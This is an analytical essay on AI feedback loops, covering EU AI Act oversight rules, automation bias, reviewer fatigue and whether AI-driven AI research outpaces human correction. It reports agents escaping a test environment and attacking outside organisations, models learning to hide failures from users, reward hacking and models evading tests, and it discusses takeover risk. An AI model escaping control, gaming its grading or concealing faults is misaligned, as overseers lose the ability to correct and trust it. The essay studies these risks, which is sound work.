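Google depends completely on its users for queries and advertising revenue, yet its own study suggested that it could serve them worse without losing revenue. This dependence gave users little influence because no single person's departure mattered and they had no easy way to leave together. Kulveit and colleagues may therefore place too much weight on dependence as a source of influence. People also need good alternatives or a way to act together, and they can lose those long before AI replaces their work.

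The search case supports the premise that power in one area helps to secure power in another, since advertising profits paid for defaults and the defaults brought in data. It also shows that courts can be slow to interrupt such a loop. But chatbots became a serious threat to Google while the case was still under way, which is evidence against assuming that such an advantage lasts forever.

Neither case tests whether AI will replace people in most roles, or whether competition will force institutions to let it. Those premises depend on how capable AI becomes and on how far the laboratories and governments racing to develop it can restrain themselves. Testing them would require evidence from organisations that have already handed over much of their work to AI, especially on whether they became slower to act on complaints from the staff and customers they no longer needed.

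## Can human overseers correct a loop, as the law expects them to?

An institution that gains from a feedback loop has little reason to correct it unless someone forces it to. The European Union's AI Act tries to force correction in "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, policing, migration, the courts and access to essential services. The Act relies heavily on human oversight, and one of its rules deals specifically with feedback loops.

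### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret the output, override a decision and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Article 14 doesn't specify how many errors an overseer has to catch.

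The EU AI Act has a specific rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although national or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. A second reviewer helps only if the two make different mistakes. If each accepts 40% of false matches independently, both will accept 16% of them. If the same resemblances mislead both reviewers, both will accept close to 40%.

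The rule on feedback loops is in Article 15(4). As worded in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, it covers only high-risk systems that "continue to learn" once they are on sale or in use. Providers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's future inputs, and must mitigate any such loops. Many systems fall outside this duty:

- **Systems that aren't high-risk.** The European Commission's *Omnibus VII* (2025), a set of slides for national delegates, gives recommender systems, content moderation and customer-service chatbots as examples.
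- **High-risk systems that don't learn after sale.** A provider that freezes each version and sells a retrained one a year later could argue that no version continues to learn, although the loop is the same.
- **Older high-risk systems**, unless their design changes significantly after the rules start to apply. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
- **Machinery**, for which the Commission must write separate rules that reflect the same requirements.

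The last two exceptions are in the amending law often called the AI Omnibus, which the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted in June.

Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems throughout their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 72* page, providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance, including, where relevant, its interactions with other AI systems. The duty does not cover sensitive operational data held by police forces.

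None of these duties has practical effect yet. In July 2026 the Omnibus postponed the rules for the uses listed above from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the rules now start on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Omnibus didn't explicitly postpone Article 72, but that article covers only high-risk systems, and no system legally counts as high-risk until the Act's definition of the term applies. The European Commission gave the same reasoning about another duty when it proposed the delay. Its guidance on monitoring plans is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the first deadline.

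The Omnibus also softened a duty to train staff. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies no longer have to ensure "a sufficient level" of AI literacy; they only have to support its development.

### One case at a time

In the Dutch benefits system, the officials who reviewed applications didn't know why a score was high, so the system would presumably fail Article 14's requirement that overseers be able to interpret the output.

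Better information would have helped those officials judge individual files, but a loop appears as a pattern across many files and several versions of a model. An official who reviews only flagged applications never sees the errors in the others. Overturning a wrong decision helps one family, but it improves the next model only if the correction reaches the training data.

Hardt's simple model of retraining gives a rough idea of how much correction is enough. If overseers remove a share c of the model's influence from the records before each retraining, the feedback strength falls from b to b × (1 − c). In the runaway case of b = 1.2 and no penalty, predictions settle if overseers remove more than a sixth of the model's influence. They settle at 2.5 times the stable signal when c = 50%, and at 6.25 times when c = 30%.

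Overseers can therefore stop a runaway loop without being perfect, but moderately good oversight can still leave a large distortion. If overseers become less careful and c drops from 30% to 10%, the loop runs away again. The calculation also assumes that their corrections are right, whereas the Dutch officials who recorded paperwork errors as fraud probably strengthened the loop.

Monitoring under Article 72 is better suited to finding such patterns, since it covers many cases over a system's lifetime. But the provider does the monitoring and may depend on its customers for data. The exception for police data also removes some of the evidence that would reveal a loop in predictive policing. Performance measures can also mislead, as with the hypothetical cancer centre whose model became more accurate because patients lost a treatment that worked.

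### Can people catch the errors?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, reviewed policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. People often can't provide the oversight that the policies require, and the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms. Green would require agencies, before they use an algorithm, to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

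Experiments provide evidence of the first flaw, though the size of the problem varies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Employers can reduce the extra effort by making it as easy to reject a suggestion as to accept it.

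*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made their own identification, then received advice from an AI system. The researchers recorded automation bias when someone switched to follow incorrect advice, which happened at a rate of 3.9% in the academy group and 9.0% in the public group. These rates are fairly low, but participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas many workplace systems show the machine's suggestion first.

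The experiment also measured only errors of commission, in which someone acts on bad advice. Pilots and people monitoring automated equipment make errors of omission too, overlooking a problem because the system didn't flag it. Errors of omission probably matter more for feedback loops, because people rarely notice missing cases.

The effect of time pressure is less clear. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which time pressure made automation-bias errors more severe but no more frequent. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on AI in pathology, finds earlier results inconsistent and suggests that the effect depends on the task.

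### Do overseers lose the skill to take over?

Even a careful overseer needs to know what a correct decision looks like. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", which Mitchell and colleagues apply to AI agents. As automation takes over more routine work, operators lose skill through lack of practice and lose track of what the system is doing. But they still have to step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need that skill and awareness.

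The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI systems highlight possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The study compared 1,443 procedures done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

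The study didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists published objections: the earlier and later patients differed in ways that affect detection, the study didn't report how long doctors spent looking, and two related measures, including the detection of advanced growths, did not fall significantly.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures in three phases. The table shows the share of procedures in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

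| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors were no better or worse after the AI was removed than before they had used it. The experienced doctors didn't change significantly either. Their confidence interval includes a drop of about 5 percentage points, so the trial makes a loss as large as the Polish one less likely but doesn't rule out a smaller one. All the doctors went through the phases in the same order, and three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 procedures or fewer in the last phase. The AI also didn't help the experienced doctors while they had it. They may not have relied on it much, which would make their skills less likely to fade.

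Randomised experiments give clearer evidence about short-term effects. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems. Some participants had a GPT-5 assistant with access to the answers, but lost it without warning before the last three problems. They solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%.

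That gap was probably larger than the true effect. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but members of the AI group could pass by copying answers. This removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak solvers remained in the AI group. In a second experiment, with 585 people in the final sample, the researchers based exclusions on a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant, unlike the difference in skipping.

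How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the randomised one, although the groups had similar scores beforehand. Participants were not paid for correct answers, and some may have lost patience when the assistant was removed.

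*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), a randomised experiment, however, found no harm. People who had used AI for a task did no worse when they answered follow-up questions about it without AI, and those with less education did slightly better. The questions were about the task they had just finished, so the result doesn't show whether they could have done a new one alone.

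The evidence is too mixed to show that using AI generally erodes expertise, but it suggests that copying answers is worse for later performance than working through a problem with help. It also suggests that employers should test reviewers without AI. In a logic-puzzle study, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI overestimated their later performance alone by 0.22 correct puzzles a minute. Those who later worked alone solved about 3.4 a minute.

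### When approvals become training data

A feedback loop could worsen these weaknesses. Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise AI agents for long periods get tired and lose skill, so they approve more of what the agents propose. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success, training favours output that is easy to approve, such as confident summaries and simplified plans. Reviewers then have even less reason to think carefully. This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval substitutes for careful checking.

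Reviewers' tiredness could change what a model learns. Suppose an agent can present a plan either in detail or as a short, confident summary. Alert reviewers approve 85% of the detailed plans but only 50% of the summaries, because the summaries leave out things they need to check. Tired reviewers approve 80% of the detailed plans and 95% of the summaries. Training on these approvals rewards detail until more than 70% of reviews come from tired people. After that, it rewards summaries, although the plans themselves are no better.

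Experiments have measured automation bias, but findings on skill loss are mixed. The evidence that reviewers of AI agents get tired is mostly self-reported. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described clicking through familiar permission requests and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. Repeated approval may therefore reflect habit or fatigue rather than trust.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that work on people's files. In 80 of them, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of approval requests in a session. In 31, the requests didn't make clear what the command would do. Because the study covers only reported problems, it can't show how often approval fails, but it shows that a person can formally authorise an action without considering it.

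Companies such as Cursor and OpenAI have used people's reactions in training. Training on tired reviewers' approvals might also make a model's output easier to approve without careful checking, but this remains a conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential" and do not measure it. Some findings make it plausible. In a study by Williams and colleagues, models trained on feedback from simulated users learned to hide failures that the users couldn't see. Anthropic's users gave above-average ratings to conversations that left them with false beliefs.

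But a developer that doesn't use raw approvals as the reward may avoid much of the problem, as Anthropic's test of its preference model suggests.

If the loop exists, it is harder to correct than most because it would make the people who have to notice it less capable. By comparison, when a recommender learns the wrong tastes, its engineers remain as capable as before.

### Adaptation, better tools and AI reviewers

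One reply is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent asks permission to act in the middle of a long plan, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. The Norwegian trial gives some support to the view that people will adapt. But people learn how far to trust a tool by discovering its mistakes, and an official who wrongly approves a benefits decision may never hear about it, while a programmer whose code crashes finds out the same day.

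Better tools could also help. Explanations of the AI's recommendations can reduce overreliance, but they can also persuade people to accept wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. Checking would be that easy with a link to the exact line of a document that supports a claim, but often not with a page of fluent reasoning.

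AI can also do some of the checking. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer examined drafts with figures from company accounts, some of them deliberately wrong. It could look up a limited number of lines in the original statements. With no lookups it caught none of the faulty drafts, because a wrong number looks just like a right one. It caught 32% with one lookup, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The experiment didn't involve human reviewers, but they presumably face the same problem when they see only an agent's summary of its work.

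The results also show a trade-off between depth and coverage. Suppose 5% of drafts are faulty and a team can make 900 lookups. If it makes one lookup for each of 900 drafts, it catches about 14 of the 45 faulty ones. If it makes nine for each of 100 drafts, it catches all 5 faulty ones in that group but never sees the other 800. Shallow checks on many random cases are better for discovering that a system has a recurring fault, but someone whose income depends on a single decision needs that decision checked thoroughly.

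Having people review only the cases the AI flags also leaves some errors uncorrected. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-aid payments. In its standard case, the AI flags 80% of the errors it can detect and reviewers correct 80% of those, so 64% of the detectable errors get fixed. One flag in five is false but still takes up a reviewer's time.

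The simulation then compared two ways to improve on a weaker AI that flags only 60% of detectable errors. With that AI alone, 17 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. Perfect detection raised the number to 21. Adding ordinary human review to the weaker AI instead raised it to 25. Ordinary review can find errors in cases that the AI didn't flag, including kinds of error that it can't detect. The success rates are assumptions, and the model leaves out the possibility that reviewers become less careful as they get used to the flags.

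AI reviewers may also share the blind spots of the system they check, especially if both come from the same base model or were trained on the same approvals. Their access to independent records therefore matters at least as much as their general ability.

### Designs that improve review, and what they cost

The best-known method is the cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept a suggestion. For example, they might have to give their own answer first, or explain why the AI could be wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs with 199 people in 2021. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people in that study relied less on wrong suggestions with these designs than with ordinary explanations, but found the stricter designs harder to use.

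Results with this and other designs have varied, according to *AI Watchdog*.

| Design | Effect on decisions | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps in one-off decisions | Reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations | Less pleasant to use |
| Three forcing designs for judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence (373 people) | Failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations | Worked especially badly for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking |
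| Partial AI solutions | Less reliance on wrong answers than with no explanation | Less effective than showing the full solution |
| Data analysis split into steps that people can edit | Better at checking and steering the result | People have to work through the steps |

A forcing step can also lose its effect with repetition. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to type meaningless text to get past the step. It recommends placing such steps where overreliance is likely and would matter, rather than at every decision. For a reviewer who handles 200 cases a day, an extra minute on each adds more than three hours, while an extra five minutes on the ten riskiest adds 50 minutes.

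Reviewers are less satisfied with steps that make them think, so a company that chooses between review screens by asking which one they prefer will tend to remove those steps. Training an agent on how smoothly its requests go through would have the same effect. To avoid this, the company would need to measure how many errors reviewers catch, for instance by planting some, and give that measure more weight than satisfaction.

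Mitchell and colleagues also propose changes to the job. Employers could enforce breaks, rotate people between assisted and unassisted work, and ensure that nobody reviews output they stand to benefit from. They could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or an agent's messages becoming easier to skim as its reviewer tires. The second sign would be early evidence of the loop that Mitchell and colleagues fear.

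This monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and people can game it. A reviewer who knows that short reviews look suspicious can leave a request open while doing something else. The proposals draw on research into fatigue and automation, but Mitchell and colleagues have not tested them together. Breaks and rotation have one advantage over forcing steps, which is that they don't depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue.

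The AI Act lets providers build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the customer to carry out. A provider can design a screen where reviewers enter their own answer first, but only the employer can schedule breaks, keep reviewers in practice and allow enough time for each case. Article 14 sets no minimum for breaks, practice or time per case.

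## Could these loops run faster than people can control them?

People lose control of a loop when correction time exceeds the time the loop takes to do serious or irreversible harm, so a fast loop can still be under control. Cursor deploys a new version of its coding model about every five hours, but a slightly worse version does little damage before the next one replaces it. The Dutch benefits loop was slow enough for anyone to follow, yet it harmed families for about seven years because nobody with the authority to stop it did so. Loop time still matters because a shorter loop lets more versions inherit a fault before anyone repairs it.

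### How long corrections take

Correction time runs from the appearance of a fault to its removal, and known cases range from about an hour to several years.

| Case | Speed of the system | Time to correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents in a British security test | Acted within a single test run | About an hour after discovery |
| Flattering version of GPT-4o | Reached all users in two days | About five days after the release began |
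| Cursor's coding model | New version about every five hours | Not published |
| Google's use of search data | Learns continuously | At least six years from the lawsuit until a rival gets data |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Operated for years | About seven years |

The shortest response time comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. On 28 July 2026, its security team noticed unusual data transfers during a test of hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, and staff contained the incident within roughly an hour of discovering it. That hour doesn't include the time the agents were active before anyone noticed. It is also close to a best case, because AISI was running the test and needed nobody's permission to stop it.

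Reverting to an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, is less reliable if a fault has passed through several generations of a model, because the earlier version may also have the fault.

The law also sets deadlines for reporting faults, but not for repairing them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large developers of the most capable models 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, ordinarily allows 15 days (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). A company that released a version every five hours could release 14 before the New York deadline and 72 before the Californian one. A report brings in a regulator, who doesn't profit from the system but still has to understand the fault and persuade or force the company to fix it. A model that gets slightly worse with each version may never cause an incident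 serious enough to report.

### When AI systems help build their successors

The worry about speed is greatest where AI systems do AI research. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November 2026, describes a potential feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. If the loop no longer needed people, it would be what researchers call recursive self-improvement. AISI warns that faster progress could outpace efforts to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards.

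An AI agent can write the code that trains the next model, generate that model's training data, or design the tests it must pass before release. A fault can reach the next model through any of these. A bug in the training code changes what the model learns, harmless-looking data can pass a hidden trait from one model to a related one, and a test written by a flawed model may fail to detect the same flaw in the next model.

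Companies have already delegated much of this work. *When AI builds itself* (Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase as of May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. At OpenAI, researchers used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August, according to the company's *Research acceleration* (2026). That ratio measures effort rather than results, and OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than such figures suggest.

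Use of agents is also uneven. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher spent more than $600 a day on computing for agents, while a researcher at the 90th percentile spent more than $7,000. Some researchers are therefore presumably supervising about ten times as much agent work as the median researcher.

Agents can also work for longer between checks. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimated it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks, and found that it was doubling about every 3.6 months. If a programmer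 checks an agent's work only when a task is finished, each check now covers up to 27 times as much work as in early 2025. Half the attempts at tasks of that length still fail, so someone has to identify the failures.

### Eight times the code, the same reviewers

Suppose a team used to write 100 changes to its software each week and spent an hour reviewing each one. With AI agents, it writes 800 changes a week but still has only 100 hours for review. If reviewers keep spending an hour per change, they can review only 100, and the team merges the other 700 unread. If they spread their time evenly, each change gets seven and a half minutes, and tired reviewers may use that time badly.

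Anthropic has run into this problem and describes human code review as a new bottleneck. The company says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts lines of code and not their quality. But the number of lines is a better measure of reviewers' workload, since they still have to read padded code.

In response, Anthropic also has Claude review every proposed change. A retrospective test found that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, the company's chatbot site. To estimate the effect of that catch rate, suppose that one change in a hundred contains a serious bug, that a careful human reviewer catches 80% of the bugs in the changes they read, and that Claude's misses are unrelated to the human's.

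| Arrangement | Serious bugs written per week | Bugs that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 changes, people review all | 1 | 0.2 |
| 800 changes, people review one in eight | 8 | 7.2 |
| The same, and AI catches a third of all bugs | 8 | 4.8 |
| The same, and AI catches 90% of all bugs | 8 | 0.7 |

The AI reviewer would have to catch 97% of bugs to get back to 0.2 a week. People can let fewer bugs through by choosing which changes to review. If the riskiest eighth of changes contains half the bugs, and people review that eighth, 3.2 bugs get through in the third arrangement instead of 4.8.

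The true catch rate may be higher than a third, because the bugs in Anthropic's test had got past the company's existing checks and were probably harder to find than most. Claude may also write fewer bugs per change than people do. But the test covered only bugs that had caused incidents, and a bug that breaks a website soon becomes obvious. A mistake in training code, or a safety test that is too easy to pass, could go unnoticed for several generations. A Claude reviewer may also miss the kinds of mistake that Claude tends to make. The misses would then not be independent, and more bugs would get through than the table shows.

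### How much faster is the research?

More code doesn't bring a proportional increase in progress. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal opinion that some colleagues reject, estimates that an eightfold rise in code multiplies researchers' total output by about 2.5. Assuming that researchers spent half their time coding before they had AI, and that AI helps only with coding, a standard economic model gives the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa lowers this figure because AI may write longer code for the same purpose and people may use it to build things of little value.

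Progress in AI also depends on compute, the processing power available for experiments and training. Kwa cites a suggestion by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that the pace of research is roughly

labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

With compute unchanged, a 2.5-fold increase in researchers' output would make research about 1.7 times as fast.

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI alone raised the pace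 about 1.8-fold. That is close to the result from Kwa's figures, but both estimates are so uncertain that the match is partly luck.

METR's main measurement is an index that combines benchmark scores. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. The index may also exaggerate overall progress. Epoch AI, a research group, found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because software can check answers automatically.

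Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid helping its competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The redactions matter because Anthropic's own safety rules depend on such measurements. In August 2026 the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, that Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low,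 but said those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

METR published that review on 5 November, sixteen weeks after the date it covers. If models are improving twice as fast as before, they advanced in those sixteen weeks as far as they once did in thirty-two. The wait can still be worthwhile. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after the report.

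### Would the acceleration feed on itself?

A doubling of speed leads to a runaway loop only if each generation speeds up research by more than the next improvement increases in difficulty. Suppose the first generation takes six months to build, each new model makes research 50% faster, and each further improvement takes 20% more work. Each generation then takes 80% as long as the one before (1.2/1.5), so the first five take 6, 4.8, 3.8, 3.1 and 2.5 months. If a thorough safety evaluation always takes three months, developers finish the fifth generation before evaluators finish testing the fourth. But if each improvement takes 65% more work, each generation takes 10% longer than the last, and evaluators gradually get more time.

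In the first case the model builders would complete infinitely many generations within 30 months, which is impossible, so something must eventually slow them down. People disagree about what that would be and whether it would happen before the models became dangerous.

Compute is the most likely limit. Under Greenblatt's formula, a tenfold increase in labour with the same compute makes research only about 3.5 times as fast. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that the recent doubling rules out the strongest claims about compute, since extra labour has already produced a large gain. A shortage of compute could still become decisive later, and some new methods may work only in larger training runs. Davidson concludes that full automation of AI research looks much nearer than before, but that a runaway acceleration afterwards looks only moderately more likely.

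Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, so readers have to take this finding largely on trust. Mowshowitz still reads the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement could be less than a year away.

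Research judgement is another possible limit. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anthropic found 129 moments where one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn and asked models what they would have done next. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Mythos Preview's suggestion above the researcher's choice 64% of the time, compared with 51% for the best model five months earlier. Those moments favoured the models by design. On 127 others, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time.

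Anthropic replies that most progress in AI is incremental and needs little inspired judgement, because researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. That seems true of past progress, but people still chose what to scale up. Even a small share of work that AI can't speed up would eventually limit the pace. If a tenth of the work takes as long as before, the whole can't go more than ten times as fast.

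Human review is one of those slow parts, partly because people use it to control the loop. A company that wants to go faster has a reason to shorten review or hand it to AI, even if nobody there wants less oversight.

*When AI Builds AI* (January 2026), which summarises an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), explains why evidence has not settled this argument. The participants made different assumptions about how AI research works, so the same data could support opposite forecasts. Someone who thinks judgement is the true limit can accept METR's doubling and say that AI has sped up only the easy parts, while someone who thinks judgement will improve like other skills can see it as an early stage of a much larger speedup. The workshop took place in July 2025, before the acceleration that METR measured, but the disagreement has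 continued. CSET warns that people may be unable to detect an extreme acceleration in advance, or to rule one out.

### The case for expecting a loss of control

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told a Toronto audience in November 2026 that he saw a "high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to *'Sock puppets'* (Forbes Australia, 2026). His worry starts with reward hacking, since models are already learning to game their grading. This is a nuisance in a coding assistant, but a much more capable system that does most of a laboratory's work could have a reason to avoid correction, which would lower its score. It could also have the means, because it would write much of the software that people use to monitor it.

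Anthropic describes a related danger, in which rare misbehaviour compounds as models build their successors. Suppose a model misbehaves in one task in 10,000, and each generation misbehaves one and a half times as often as the last. After ten generations the rate is about one in 170. If checks remove half of the misbehaviour from each generation, the rate instead falls to about one in 180,000. The rate falls whenever checks remove more than a third. Speed matters because people need time to find out whether their checks are good enough. Ten generations take a decade if a new one appears every year, but less than a year if one appears every month.

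The calculation assumes that developers can detect the misbehaviour. If a model behaved well whenever it recognised a test, it would pass the checks and the fault would remain.

Developers have already seen agents act against their wishes. Kahn reports that in the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. People could still intervene, and OpenAI paused some training in response. But the company acknowledges that it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way to aligned, full RSI", meaning full recursive self-improvement by systems that still follow human intentions.

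METR is less worried about current risk. In an October 2026 review of Anthropic's writing on misalignment in high-stakes settings, METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low as of July. It based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities, and much less on safeguards or training. It called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". If limited capabilities keep the risk low, that protection shrinks as the models improve, and Kinniment and colleagues found them improving quickly.

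### The case that people will keep up

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new capabilities change the world slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous, because people and organisations have to learn how to use them. A hospital, for example, won't replace its procedures each time a lab releases a model. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect familiar methods, such as audits, monitoring and restricted access, to keep AI systems under control. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that the models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

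Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt that a faster laboratory would transform the whole economy within months. Even Anthropic agrees that more intelligence can't reveal a drug's effects over decades or make an election happen sooner. But slow adoption is a weaker reason to expect people to keep control inside the laboratories. CSET found that companies often use new models for their own research before releasing them.

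Self-reports may also exaggerate how much AI has changed work in the laboratories. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic researchers, the median estimate was that AI had raised their output about fourfold. Kwa recalls an earlier METR trial in which programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The models have improved greatly since then, and the people in the trial had less experience with AI, but their error shows why staff impressions are poor evidence.

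The most hopeful argument is that AI could shorten correction time too. In an April 2026 experiment, Anthropic had a team of Claude agents work on the open safety problem of whether a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. On a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance (0%) to that of the strong model trained on correct answers (100%), two people's methods reached 23% in about a week. The agents' methods reached 97%, using 800 hours of combined agent time and about $18,000 of compute.

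The result is impressive, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. As with other research, AI speeds up safety research most when there is a score to raise. Much of oversight has no such score, because the hard part is noticing a problem that nobody thought to measure. METR's finding about AI-designed evaluations is therefore discouraging, since overseers would need more of those evaluations. If AI speeds up building models more than checking them, overseers can correct problems faster than before and still fall behind.

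### Slowing the loop on purpose

If people can't correct errors quickly enough, they can try to slow the loops down. Kahn reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. According to Brinsa, in the same month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down.

Anthropic wrote in its June essay that it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers did so too and each could verify that the others had stopped. An agreement would have to cover several well-funded laboratories in more than one country and specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides.

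Verification is the hardest part. Anthropic compares the task to arms control, where agreements such as the intermediate-range nuclear missile treaty relied on inspection systems that took decades to build. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and the chips it uses have many ordinary purposes. Companies would also have a strong incentive to cheat, because one that secretly continued could take the lead.

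Some observers doubt Anthropic's motives. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that the company published the essay days after confidentially filing to sell shares to the public. In February it had dropped a promise never to train a model unless it could guarantee in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that stopping alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while competitors pressed ahead. The conditions for a joint pause are so demanding that a company could endorse one without expecting ever to stop. But Kaplan's reasoning has some merit, since a pause by the most careful developer could leave a less careful one in the lead.

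A company could still take the narrower step, on its own, of merging AI-written changes to training code and safety tests only as fast as people can properly review them, while letting agents work freely on everything else. In the example of 800 changes a week, the team could then spend its 100 hours on the changes most likely to affect a successor. The company would lose some speed, but much less than in a full pause, and an outside auditor could check the review records without searching the world for hidden training runs.

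## Which assumptions about data, incentives and oversight need testing, and how?

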